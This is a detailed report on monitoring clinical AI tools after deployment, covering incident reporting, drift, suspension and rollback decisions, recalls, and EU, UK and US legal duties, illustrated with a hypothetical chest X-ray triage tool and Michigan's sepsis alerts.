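The software version is easy to leave out of an incident report and hard to reconstruct later. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. If a hospital reports a fault in March without the version, the manufacturer may spend weeks looking for the fault in software that the hospital did not install until April.

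A tool built on a language model needs a fuller record because its output can vary between runs. The hospital should save the exact draft, the final text the clinician signed, the model version and the instructions the model received. For a scribe, the input is the recording of the consultation. If the supplier deletes recordings after a few days, nobody can check whether the patient mentioned an allergy recorded in the draft.

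Busy clinicians won't type all this into a form, so the software should attach the versions, input, output and times when they press a button. The clinician then only has to add what she saw, what she did and why she was worried. The hospital has to remove the patient's identity before sending the report outside. It also has to keep the logs long enough for errors to come to light. Helsedirektoratet notes that the AI Act makes hospitals responsible for retaining them, and the Act's minimum is six months. That is long enough for a missed collapsed lung, but a missed breast cancer may be found only at the next screening, two or three years later.

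### Near misses and corrected errors

Near misses are useful partly because they far outnumber harmful incidents. Suppose one in 50 of the collapsed-lung tool's misses seriously harms a patient. In a normal year, its 50 misses include, on average, one harmful incident and 49 near misses. If the tool's sensitivity falls to 80%, the averages rise to two harmful incidents and 98 near misses. Two incidents would not stand out, since even a normal year has about a one in four chance of producing two or more. If staff recorded the near misses, the doubling would be hard to explain as chance.

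A near miss can also show what prevented the harm. If a radiographer saw the collapsed lung and rang the radiologist, the hospital learns that this safeguard works and is worth keeping. It learns that it had no safeguard if the radiologist opened the X-ray early because she clicked on the wrong patient.

Clinicians seldom report AI errors that they have corrected, because correcting them is part of their ordinary work. A doctor can fix a wrong dose in an AI scribe's draft in ten seconds, but filling in an incident form might take ten minutes. She may also see nothing unusual in the error if the supplier has told her to expect some.

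The few figures available suggest that many near misses go unreported. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 American reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and only 4% near misses. Near misses are presumably far more common than harm in everyday care, so most must be missing from these reports. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Only 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. If all of them were among the 31%, roughly 27 of the 38 people who had seen an error knew of none that had reached a patient or affected a decision. Most respondents worked in quality, safety, risk or compliance, so the survey is a poor guide to how often clinicians see errors.

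A hospital should ask for a full report on a corrected error if the error could have caused serious harm, if it keeps happening, or if staff caught it only by luck. Reporting every error in full would take too much time. Each of the hospital's radiologists sees about 99 false flags and two misses from the collapsed-lung tool a year. At ten minutes per report, reporting them all would take nearly 17 hours, while reporting only the misses would take 20 minutes. The hospital can count the false flags from its logs.

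### What the American reports reveal

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Of these reports, 319 concerned a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and 275 a home blood glucose monitor, so two products accounted for 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but the top four product types in their table account for only 82%. A hospital will learn little from these reports about how radiology tools fail.

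Manufacturers and other reporters had classified 857 of the events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and neither report gave any reason to think the monitor was responsible.

The 943 reports also omit a lot. None gives the location of the event, 32% lack the date (compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general), and 30% lack the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). Manufacturers sometimes asked for more information, but the user did not reply or refused to help. A more basic difficulty, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, is that device classifications have no codes for AI, so researchers have to search for each product in ways that differ between regulators' databases.

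An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), covered 429 reports on AI devices. Of these, 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI, and 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. The true share could therefore be as high as 60%, and the estimate is too uncertain to be much use.

Only 52 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied (5.8%) had a report in MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse events for a similar share (5.2%), lower than for devices without AI. AI devices may injure fewer people, since most are software for reading images and cannot break inside a patient. Their failures are also easier to miss, because an X-ray that the software wrongly leaves unflagged attracts no attention, while the patient and doctor usually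 find out when a pacemaker fails.

### Why report counts do not give an error rate

The number of reports about a tool depends on much more than how often it is wrong:

reports = outputs × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose tool A reads a million X-rays a year and misses an abnormality on 0.1% of them, or 1,000. Tool B reads 100,000 and misses an abnormality on 0.3%, or 300. If clinicians notice 90% of the misses and report 2% of those they notice, tool A will have 18 reports and tool B about five, although tool B misses abnormalities three times as often. If tool B's users then come to trust it and notice only half its misses, its reports will fall to three. Automation bias can therefore make a tool look safer in an incident database when its use has become more dangerous.

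MAUDE does not record how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Babic and colleagues add that the two products with the most reports may have so many only because their manufacturers are the most diligent about reporting. They also found only two reports about a remote patient monitoring system. In both, the system failed to send an emergency alert to the right people, which could have been fatal in other circumstances.

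A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. If a hospital trains its staff to report AI problems and the number of reports doubles, the tool has probably not become worse. Reports still show that a type of failure exists, and one good report about missing ages can be enough to get that problem fixed everywhere. To find out how common a failure is, the hospital has to count it in its own data.

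### Why drift rarely looks like an incident

When a tool slowly gets worse, each error looks much like the errors it has always made. A radiologist who sees a couple of extra misses a year has no reason to describe any of them as a new fault.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because each leaves a 20% chance that the patient doesn't have the disease. Only the results for the whole group show that the tool is malfunctioning, but American incident reports are about individual events. Babic and colleagues conclude that the FDA's system has no means of reporting drift.

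On paper, European law is better suited to reporting drift. Its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance, and manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in certain incidents that are not individually serious. But a manufacturer can detect such an increase only if hospitals send it their results. In Britain, a national commission recommended in September 2026 that manufacturers have a process for reporting declining performance, according to HTN.

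Babic and colleagues propose that American manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a tool's training data or the conditions of its use. This would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but Babic and colleagues accept that the mix of patients a tool is used on can change without the manufacturer noticing. The hospital often has the evidence first. If its cumulative sum raises an alarm and a check of the images confirms that the tool's performance has declined, the hospital should report the decline as one problem, with the figures attached, without waiting for it to harm someone.

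### Tool, user or workflow

In the case of the missing ages, the engineer could have prevented the delay by checking that the upgraded machines still recorded patients' ages, the manufacturer by labelling rejected X-rays, and the hospital by checking each day that the tool was processing every eligible X-ray. If the incident form asks for a single cause, the manufacturer will probably choose the upgrade and the hospital the display.

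Real reports have the same problem. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who had a negative result from HeartFlow, a tool that analyses blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a further scan showed that the result had been wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, but after investigating, it blamed an analyst's mistake and not the software. Many of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were also user errors, such as using expired test strips.

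User error belongs in an incident report, and American rules explicitly include it. If many people make the same mistake with a tool, the design or the training may be at fault. Ren and colleagues found reports or notices of usage problems for 31 devices. Manufacturers recalled 12 of these (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment for other factors, the recall rate was about three times as high for devices with usage problems, though the estimate was very uncertain (95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.71).

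Babic and colleagues want an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone reports them. That would make the database more accurate, but it could delay warnings to other hospitals. It seems better to report quickly and correct the stated cause later. This also makes reporting easier for clinicians, who don't have to decide whether they, a colleague or the software was to blame. 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* summarises an ECRI report that lists staff shortages and a culture of blame among the reasons health workers keep quiet about safety problems. Putting "what happened?" before "who was responsible?" on the reporting form might help a little.

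### Yellow Card and the British reforms

The MHRA's (2026) summary of 761 responses to a call for evidence on AI regulation suggested that some British healthcare professionals have limited awareness that the Yellow Card reporting scheme covers medical devices, including those with AI. The summary does not give a number, and the respondents had volunteered, so it cannot show how common this is. One healthcare professional asked for a central system modelled on Yellow Card to collect errors, invented content and misdiagnoses, although Yellow Card already does this for tools that are medical devices.

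Healthcare professionals also told the MHRA that workload leads to underreporting of safety incidents in general, and respondents asked for guidance on what to report and what to leave out. That guidance would probably help more than further publicity for the Yellow Card scheme, because a doctor who knows about the scheme still has to decide whether a corrected sentence in a letter is worth reporting.

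The national commission recommended clearer and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information (Mondaq, *Regulating AI In Healthcare*). It also wants the public to be able to search for adverse incidents involving a particular AI device (government press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). This would be welcome, but the search results should show how widely hospitals use each device. Otherwise the most widely used tools will tend to look the most dangerous, and hospitals that report conscientiously will make their suppliers look worse.

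The MHRA accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October 2026. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that this changes no law immediately and that a detailed plan is due by spring 2027. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has started investigating AI scribes and similar tools in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Such an investigation could fill part of the gap left by device reporting because it can examine software that is not legally a device and how staff use it.

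### ECRI's reporting network

Since 1972, ECRI has run a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical devices and technology. In August 2026 it extended the service to AI errors, malfunctions and near misses, such as errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. Clinicians and hospitals can report problems with any AI tool used in patient care, including scribes and chatbots, even if they are not medical devices.

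ECRI's clinicians and engineers assess and investigate each report, then tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators, with advice on reducing the risk. This addresses two weaknesses of MAUDE, because someone independent of the manufacturer examines the event and the reporter hears back. But reporting to ECRI is voluntary and does not replace legally required reports, so a hospital may have to describe the same event two or three times. A hospital could reduce this burden by having clinicians report each event once to its safety team, which would then send one well-documented report to each organisation.

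Nobody can yet tell how well the extended network works. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November 2026 that it had begun to receive reports about AI. The article gives no number and describes no findings. The most informative early result would be a hazard report that led a manufacturer to correct a tool. Many submissions would show that clinicians were willing to use the service, but if most lacked the tool's version, input and output, ECRI would have the same trouble as the researchers who studied MAUDE.

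## Suspending and withdrawing a tool

A hospital that has found a fault in an AI tool still has to decide whether to keep using it. "Who has the authority?" asked ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, at a conference in November 2026. He wanted health systems to settle this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management points out that overriding one output, suspending the tool across a unit and bringing it back are separate decisions, and someone has to be responsible for each. For the collapsed-lung tool, the hypothetical hospital could arrange them like this:

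| Decision | Who can make it | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | The clinician reading the X-ray or treating the patient | The image, the notes and the patient | At once |
| Restrict the tool to some patients | The lead radiologist for the tool | Errors concentrated in one machine, site or age group | A day or two |
| Suspend it in a unit or the whole hospital | The senior radiologist on duty in an emergency, otherwise the hospital's AI committee | A dangerous fault, or a decline that makes working without the tool safer | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise days |
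| Roll back to an earlier version | The committee, if the manufacturer still supplies that version | A problem that began with an update | Hours to days |
| Recall it across the market | The manufacturer, or a regulator if the manufacturer fails to act | A fault that could affect other hospitals | Days to months |
| Return it to service | The committee | A known cause and a tested repair | Days to weeks |

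Someone who is there when the tool fails has to have the authority to switch it off in an emergency. If flags start to appear on the wrong patients' X-rays at 2 a.m., a committee that meets monthly cannot help, so the radiologist on duty should be able to switch the tool off and explain later. If she has overreacted, the committee can switch it back on in the morning, and the hospital will have lost one or two correct flags at most.

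### Michigan's sepsis alerts in 2020

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision. According to Piatek, nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt "untenable". The alerts came from the original Epic Sepsis Model, which researchers later found had missed two thirds of sepsis cases there.

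Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the extra alerts to drift. The pandemic changed the patients and therefore the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a fever that would once have pointed to sepsis could now mean COVID-19. They call the alerts spurious but don't report how many were wrong.

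*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The study did not measure accuracy, and it suggests that the share rose because planned operations had been cancelled and the remaining patients were sicker.

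The pause was reasonable under either explanation. Nurses had no time to respond to so many alerts, and even a correct alert could start a treatment routine designed for bacterial sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee, co-wrote both papers, so an outsider might have judged the decision less favorably. Neither paper explains how the hospital would decide when to resume the alerts.

The weekly figures also suggest that a hospital could have acted sooner if it had tracked the share of patients with an alert instead of the number of alerts. In the third week after the first case, the 24 hospitals had 1,042 alerts a day, only 6% more than in their busiest week before the pandemic. But their wards were emptying, and the share of patients with an alert had already reached 15%, having never exceeded 10% before. A trigger based on the share would have prompted a review about a week before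 Michigan's pause. This is easy to see in hindsight, and Michigan's own figures may have differed from the combined figures.

### Comparing the tool with the fallback

Michigan's alerts were taking up nurses' time, so switching them off helped immediately. The case for switching off the collapsed-lung tool is much weaker. If its sensitivity has fallen to 80%, it misses 100 of the 500 patients with a collapsed lung each year. But it still moves the other 400 to the front of the queue, and they would have to wait their turn without it.

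The earlier example assumed that one in 50 of the patients whom the tool misses comes to serious harm. If the same share applies to everyone with a collapsed lung who waits in the ordinary queue, a year looks like this:

| | Tool at 90% | Tool at 80% | Tool off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs moved forward | 450 | 400 | 0 |
| Collapsed lungs in the ordinary queue | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Patients seriously harmed | 1 | 2 | 10 |
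| False alarms | 2,475 | 2,475 | 0 |

The decline in sensitivity harms one more patient a year, but switching the tool off would harm eight more on top of that. The figure of ten in the last column may even be too low, because the tool tends to miss faint collapses, while switching it off would also delay detection of large ones.

False alarms change this comparison very little. Suppose a flagged X-ray waits 30 minutes and an unflagged one waits four hours. The tool changes the order of the radiologists' work but not the amount, so without it every X-ray would wait about 3 hours and 48 minutes. The flags therefore make each of the other patients wait about 12 minutes longer. If false alarms rose tenfold, however, half of all X-rays would be flagged, and a flag would hardly shorten the wait.

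Misplaced trust could do much more damage. Suppose emergency doctors treat a missing flag as an all-clear and send home some of the 100 missed patients, whom they would otherwise have kept. If one in five of these patients comes to serious harm, instead of one in 50, the tool becomes worse than no tool once doctors have sent home more than 44 of the 100:

8 / (0.20 − 0.02) ≈ 44

The 8 is the number of patients the tool would protect if it stayed on, and it depends on what the hospital does when the tool is off. If radiologists then read every emergency X-ray first, and those X-rays include 350 of the 500 collapsed lungs, only 150 patients wait and three come to harm. The tool protects only one more patient a year than this fallback, and six wrongly discharged patients are enough to cancel its benefit.

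Restricting a tool can work better than leaving it fully on or switching it off. If the problem is misplaced trust, the hospital can hide the flags from the emergency department and keep them on the radiologists' list. If the whole decline comes from the new X-ray machines, which take 30% of the images, the tool still catches 315 of the 350 collapsed lungs on the older machines but only 85 of the 150 on the new ones. Radiologists could read all the new machines' X-rays (about 41 a day) ahead of routine work. Together with the flags from the older machines, this would bring forward 465 of the 500 patients with collapsed lungs, more than the tool did before its decline. Other patients would wait somewhat longer.

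When a hospital suspends a tool that reports normal X-rays by itself, radiologists read those X-rays instead. A hospital with enough radiologists can suspend such a tool on fairly weak evidence, because patients lose little if the tool turns out to have been working properly.

### Setting triggers in advance

A hospital should decide in advance which findings lead to which action, because during a crisis staff are busy and the people who championed a tool may find reasons to keep it. To decide, it should weigh the harm of acting too early against that of acting too late.

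Suspending the collapsed-lung tool too early does a surprising amount of harm. If the hospital switches it off for two weeks to investigate a cumulative sum alarm that turns out to be false, about 17 patients with a collapsed lung lose their place at the front of the queue. An undetected fall in sensitivity to 80% makes one patient a week lose that place, so the unnecessary suspension does as much damage as about 18 weeks of undetected decline. The hospital should therefore investigate an alarm while the tool stays on.

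The balance is different for a tool that calculates drug doses. Suppose a faulty version would harm ten more patients a week than doctors who work out the doses themselves, and a sound version would harm one fewer. If *p* is the probability of a fault, suspension does less harm on average when:

10 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

The hospital should suspend the dosing tool once *p* exceeds one in 11, or about 9%, and investigate afterwards, even though the tool is probably working. It should keep the collapsed-lung tool on however likely a fall to 80% is, because the fallback is poor and even the declined version helps.

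A hospital should suspend a tool immediately, without waiting for statistics, if it flags the wrong patients' X-rays or if a single incident report reveals a dangerous fault. A hospital could also require a review if staff acknowledge fewer than half of a tool's alerts. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. When staff ignore that many alerts, they have largely withdrawn the tool themselves, but nobody has made a decision to withdraw it, arranged a fallback or kept a record.

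### The duty to suspend under the EU AI Act

European hospitals will have less freedom to weigh a tool against its fallback. Under the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital using a high-risk system must suspend it if the hospital has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay". These duties apply even if the risk is unproven and nobody has been harmed.

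The Act's definition of "risk" is difficult to apply here. It comes from EU product law and covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's intended purpose. Article 26 makes no exception for a tool whose fallback is worse. A hospital could argue that the collapsed-lung tool at 80% presents no unacceptable risk because it still leaves patients better off, but an authority could reply that the manufacturer promised 90%. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission is to write guidelines on applying Article 26, which would be a good place to settle this question.

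The duty takes effect in August 2028, along with the Act's other high-risk rules. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (White & Case, 2026) confirms this date for medical devices. Systems already on the market by then fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged tool that was put on the market in 2027 without this duty, although its patients face the same dangers.

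Article 26 also requires hospitals to give the people who oversee a system the necessary authority, along with training and support. A hospital would struggle to meet that requirement if its overseer had to ask a committee before stopping a dangerous tool.

### Rolling back

Participants at the MHRA workshop distinguished three kinds of rollback: to the tool's previous version, to a different AI version, or to working without AI. They wanted a predetermined change control plan to define when to roll back a planned change, how the manufacturer retires old versions and how users are told. If a safety problem prompts the rollback, the manufacturer should also include it in post-market surveillance. Otherwise one hospital could return to the old version while others, unaware of the problem, install the faulty one.

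Rolling back a tool helps only if an update to it caused the problem. At the Scottish breast-screening service, the mammography machines had changed but the AI tool had not, so an older version of the tool might have done just as badly on the new images. The hospital can check whether a rollback would help by running both versions on the cases that went wrong.

Returning to an older version also leaves some of the newer version's results in patients' records. With the lung-nodule tool described earlier, the hospital would have to run the affected scans through the old version, or mark their measurements as unreliable, before comparing them with later scans.

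### Recalls and regulators' powers

A hospital that suspends a tool protects only its own patients, while the manufacturer can act wherever the tool is used. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's Medical Device Regulation, requires the manufacturer to take corrective action and inform the authorities when it finds through its surveillance that such action is needed.

Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* reproduces the authorities' powers. Under Article 94, a national authority must evaluate a device if it has reason to believe that the device may present an unacceptable risk. The evidence can come from incident reports, market surveillance or elsewhere, so a hospital's audit could start the process. If the authority finds an unacceptable risk, Article 95 obliges it to demand corrective action without delay, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the device in proportion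 to the risk. Article 98 allows the European Commission to order such measures in every member state. (EU law uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than hospitals do. It means stopping further supply, while a recall brings back devices that users already have.)

Medical device recalls in the United States are mostly voluntary. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, explain that the FDA can order one in the rare cases where a company fails to recall a device that endangers health. A recall can mean removing or correcting a product, so a hospital that receives a recall notice for its software may only need to install a fix. The hospital has to read the notice to find out whether it can use the tool in the meantime.

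Britain's national commission wants regulators to be able to withdraw approval from AI products that stop working effectively and to penalise developers whose products fall short, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. Tying withdrawal to effectiveness would help regulators deal with drift, since a tool's performance may decline without ever causing an obvious accident.

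### What studies of recalls have found

Recalls of AI devices are uncommon. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, and delayed or lost functions for 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably have little to do with AI.

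Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route. This difference overstates the case for watching new tools closely, because many AI devices were themselves new and their later recalls had not had time to happen. For the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. A hospital that monitored a tool intensively for only its first year would have missed more than half of these problems.

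Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but the difference became small and very uncertain after they adjusted for other factors. Hardware was more strongly associated with recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Some recalls of the combined devices may concern faults in the equipment rather than the AI.

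Chen and colleagues examined the causes that manufacturers gave for 162 recalls:

| Cause | Recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% |
| Still under investigation | 37 | 23% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% |
| Process design | 11 | 7% |
| Process control | 11 | 7% |
| Changes to software or their control | 7 | 4% |
| Other causes | 15 | 9% |

Software causes together accounted for 46% of these recalls, compared with 9% for devices in general. Few recalls concerned updates, even though updates can alter a tool's results so much, perhaps because a manufacturer can often repair a faulty update with another one. Lee and colleagues could not count repairs that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so their totals probably understate how often AI software needs correcting.

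Recalls can also take a long time to close. At the end of Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recalls remained unresolved, including 20 that were more than three years old. A hospital therefore needs its own plan for working for months with a restricted tool, or without the tool.

### When the hospital depends on the tool

A plan to go back to working without AI may fail in practice. The MHRA's workshop participants warned that doing so could be burdensome or unrealistic, because staffing and ways of working adapt to a tool.

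Suppose a clinic has used an AI scribe for a year and now books 14 patients a session instead of 12. If the supplier suspends the scribe, the doctors have to write their own notes for 14 patients, and the next few weeks' appointments are already full. The clinic could keep some later slots free, or agree in advance which appointments to postpone.

The problem is worse when a tool replaces work entirely. If an autonomous tool cleared 42% of the hypothetical hospital's chest X-rays, the average in Vasilev and colleagues' review, suspending it would return about 400 X-rays a week to the radiologists. At two minutes each, that is more than 13 hours of reading a week. A hospital that had left a radiologist's post empty because of the tool would have about 1,600 unread X-rays after a month. It needs spare reading time or a contract with an outside reporting service before the tool goes live, and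 should count the cost as part of the tool's price.

Responsibility for keeping the service running is unclear in Britain. Workshop participants said that NHS-style safety standards place strong obligations on the deployer, while device law has a different emphasis. They thought a business continuity plan should cover a major outage, rather than the manufacturer's change control plan.

### Testing the plan with drills

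Health Data Management recommends drills and incident reviews to find out whether a suspension plan works. The hypothetical hospital could start with a tabletop exercise in which the tool's flags are found to be wrong at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Staff would work out who answers the phone, whether that person has the password, and whether the contract lets them switch the tool off without the supplier's help.

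Staff would learn more from a live drill on a quiet afternoon. With extra radiologists on hand, they would switch the tool off for two hours and time how long it takes for everyone who uses its flags to find out. They should also time the fallback, because a rule to read emergency X-rays first is little use if staff cannot sort the reading list that way.

The drill should check what users see while the tool is off. Unless the screen marks each X-ray "AI off", doctors who took a missing flag as reassurance will now be reassured about every X-ray, which could endanger patients.

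### Returning a tool to service

Before the hospital puts the collapsed-lung tool back into use, it needs to know what went wrong and whether the repair works. It should run the repaired tool on the X-rays that caused the alarm, but passing a dozen cases is weak evidence, particularly if the manufacturer used those cases to make the repair. Archived X-rays from the affected machines are a better test.

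Waiting for proof from new patients would take about seven weeks in shadow mode, the time needed to collect the 69 confirmed cases from the earlier calculation. A properly repaired tool could have moved about 62 of those patients forward. It seems better to rely on the archive, run the tool in shadow mode for a few days to check its connections, and then switch it on for one site or group of machines at a time.

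The committee should set a date for this decision on the day it suspends the tool. Otherwise a temporary suspension could last for months because each person assumes that someone else is dealing with it. Once the tool is back in use, the hospital can restart the cumulative sum at zero and lower its threshold from 3 to 2 for the first few months. The hospital would then detect another fall to 80% after about three and a half weeks instead of five, but false alarms would occur at a rate of two or three a year.

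## What the law requires of manufacturers, hospitals and regulators

Most of the monitoring described so far is good practice for hospitals but not a legal duty. Device law in the European Union, Britain and the United States requires manufacturers to monitor a tool after sale. None of the three requires hospitals to measure a purchased tool's accuracy on their own patients. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to monitor AI devices from August 2028, but a reform now before the European Parliament could remove that duty before it takes effect.

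### The surveillance cycle

Post-market surveillance is a cycle in which the manufacturer uses experience of a device to correct it and to revise its estimate of the risks. The UK Government's *Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* cover every step. Take the earlier fault in which upgraded X-ray machines stopped recording patients' ages, and the collapsed-lung tool rejected the images:

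| Step | What the manufacturer must do | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decide how to collect data, which values will trigger a new look at the risks, and how to test for a rise in incidents | Look again if the tool rejects more than 1 in 200 eligible X-rays |
| Collect data | Gather incidents, complaints, users' experience and information about similar products | A hospital reports 61 rejections in a week |
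| Analyse | Look for trends and compare them with the plan | 61 of about 960 X-rays is 6%, far above the limit |
| Correct | Reduce the risk as soon as possible, then check that the correction works | Warn all customers and release a version that labels rejected X-rays "not analysed" |
| Report | Summarise the findings and corrections at fixed intervals | Describe the fault, the warning and the new version |
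| Update the risk assessment | Revise the estimated risks, the instructions and the design documents | Add equipment upgrades as a cause of rejected images |

If a correction is meant to prevent serious incidents, the manufacturer must normally assess its risks and send the regulator a draft of the warning first. In an urgent case, it can act first and send the documents afterwards. Once the correction is finished, the manufacturer must give the regulator evidence that it was effective.

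Manufacturers must report every three years on class I devices (the lowest risk), every two years on class IIa devices and every year on class IIb and III devices. Reports on devices above class I must also describe the patients, estimate their number and, where practicable, estimate how often they use the device. These reports are far too infrequent to give timely warning of problems. Between reports, the manufacturer must watch for trends and correct a dangerous fault whenever it finds one.

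The second step is the weak point because the regulations do not require hospitals to supply data. They define surveillance as proactive, so a manufacturer cannot just wait for complaints, but it could still miss a fault that a hospital does not report. If the hospital in the example had fixed its machines and told nobody, the manufacturer might have learned of the fault only when it harmed someone elsewhere.

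### European duties now and in 2028

Manufacturers in the EU have had similar duties since 2021 under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer must update its safety report at least every two years. Private companies called notified bodies certify these devices and see the reports, while national authorities supervise the market.

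The AI Act will add duties on both reviewing outputs and monitoring the whole system. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. The Act does not require a clinician to check every output. Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including data that hospitals may provide.

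Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to competent people and to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the hospital's duty depends heavily on what the manufacturer writes. If the manufacturer of the collapsed-lung tool calls for an audit of 200 flagged X-rays every quarter, the hospital has to do it, but if the manufacturer writes only "monitor performance regularly", a quick check of a dashboard might be enough.

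None of these three articles applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 72 belongs to a part of the Act that began to apply in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes medical devices high-risk does not apply until 2028.

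| Rule | Who must follow it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance under the Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | Applies |
| Support for staff's AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Manufacturers and hospitals | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Manufacturers | From 2 August 2028 |
| Oversight and monitoring in use (Article 26) | Hospitals | From 2 August 2028 |
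| Post-market monitoring under the AI Act (Article 72) | Manufacturers | No effect on devices until 2 August 2028 |

Under the literacy duty, a hospital must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course on the collapsed-lung tool's purpose and error rates would probably be enough.

A more useful change in July 2026 created a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct a bias that could affect people's health. Hospitals can use it now, but they are not required to look for bias. They may not pass the data to anyone else under this provision, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A hospital could therefore compare the tool's sensitivity between ethnic groups and send the manufacturer the figures, but not the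 patients' records.

The exemption for tools on the market before August 2028 also covers later copies of the same design. A private hospital that buys an unchanged tool in 2030 could therefore still be exempt from Article 26. Because a significant design change would end the exemption, manufacturers have a reason to put off improvements.

### The dispute over Europe's two sets of rules

From 2028, manufacturers of AI devices will have to satisfy both the AI Act and device law. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already protects patients equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching parts of the Act. The parts they could skip include Article 14, on design for oversight, but not Article 72, on post-market monitoring. Hospitals would keep their duties under Article 26. The Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans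 by September 2027, with a voluntary template instead of the compulsory one it had planned.

In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed a simpler device law and a change to the AI Act's list of product laws (European Commission, 2025). Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that this would make device law the main framework for AI devices. The proposal would move device law to a section of the list to which almost none of the Act applies directly, as the July regulation did for machinery. Hospitals would then lose their duties under Article 26 before these had ever applied, unless replacement duties were added to device law.

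Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and have the Commission write rules suited to AI devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament should vote in mid-December and can then negotiate with the Council, which represents national governments. The negotiations may be difficult because, according to the trade association MedTech Europe, the Council insisted on keeping both sets of requirements in the July law.

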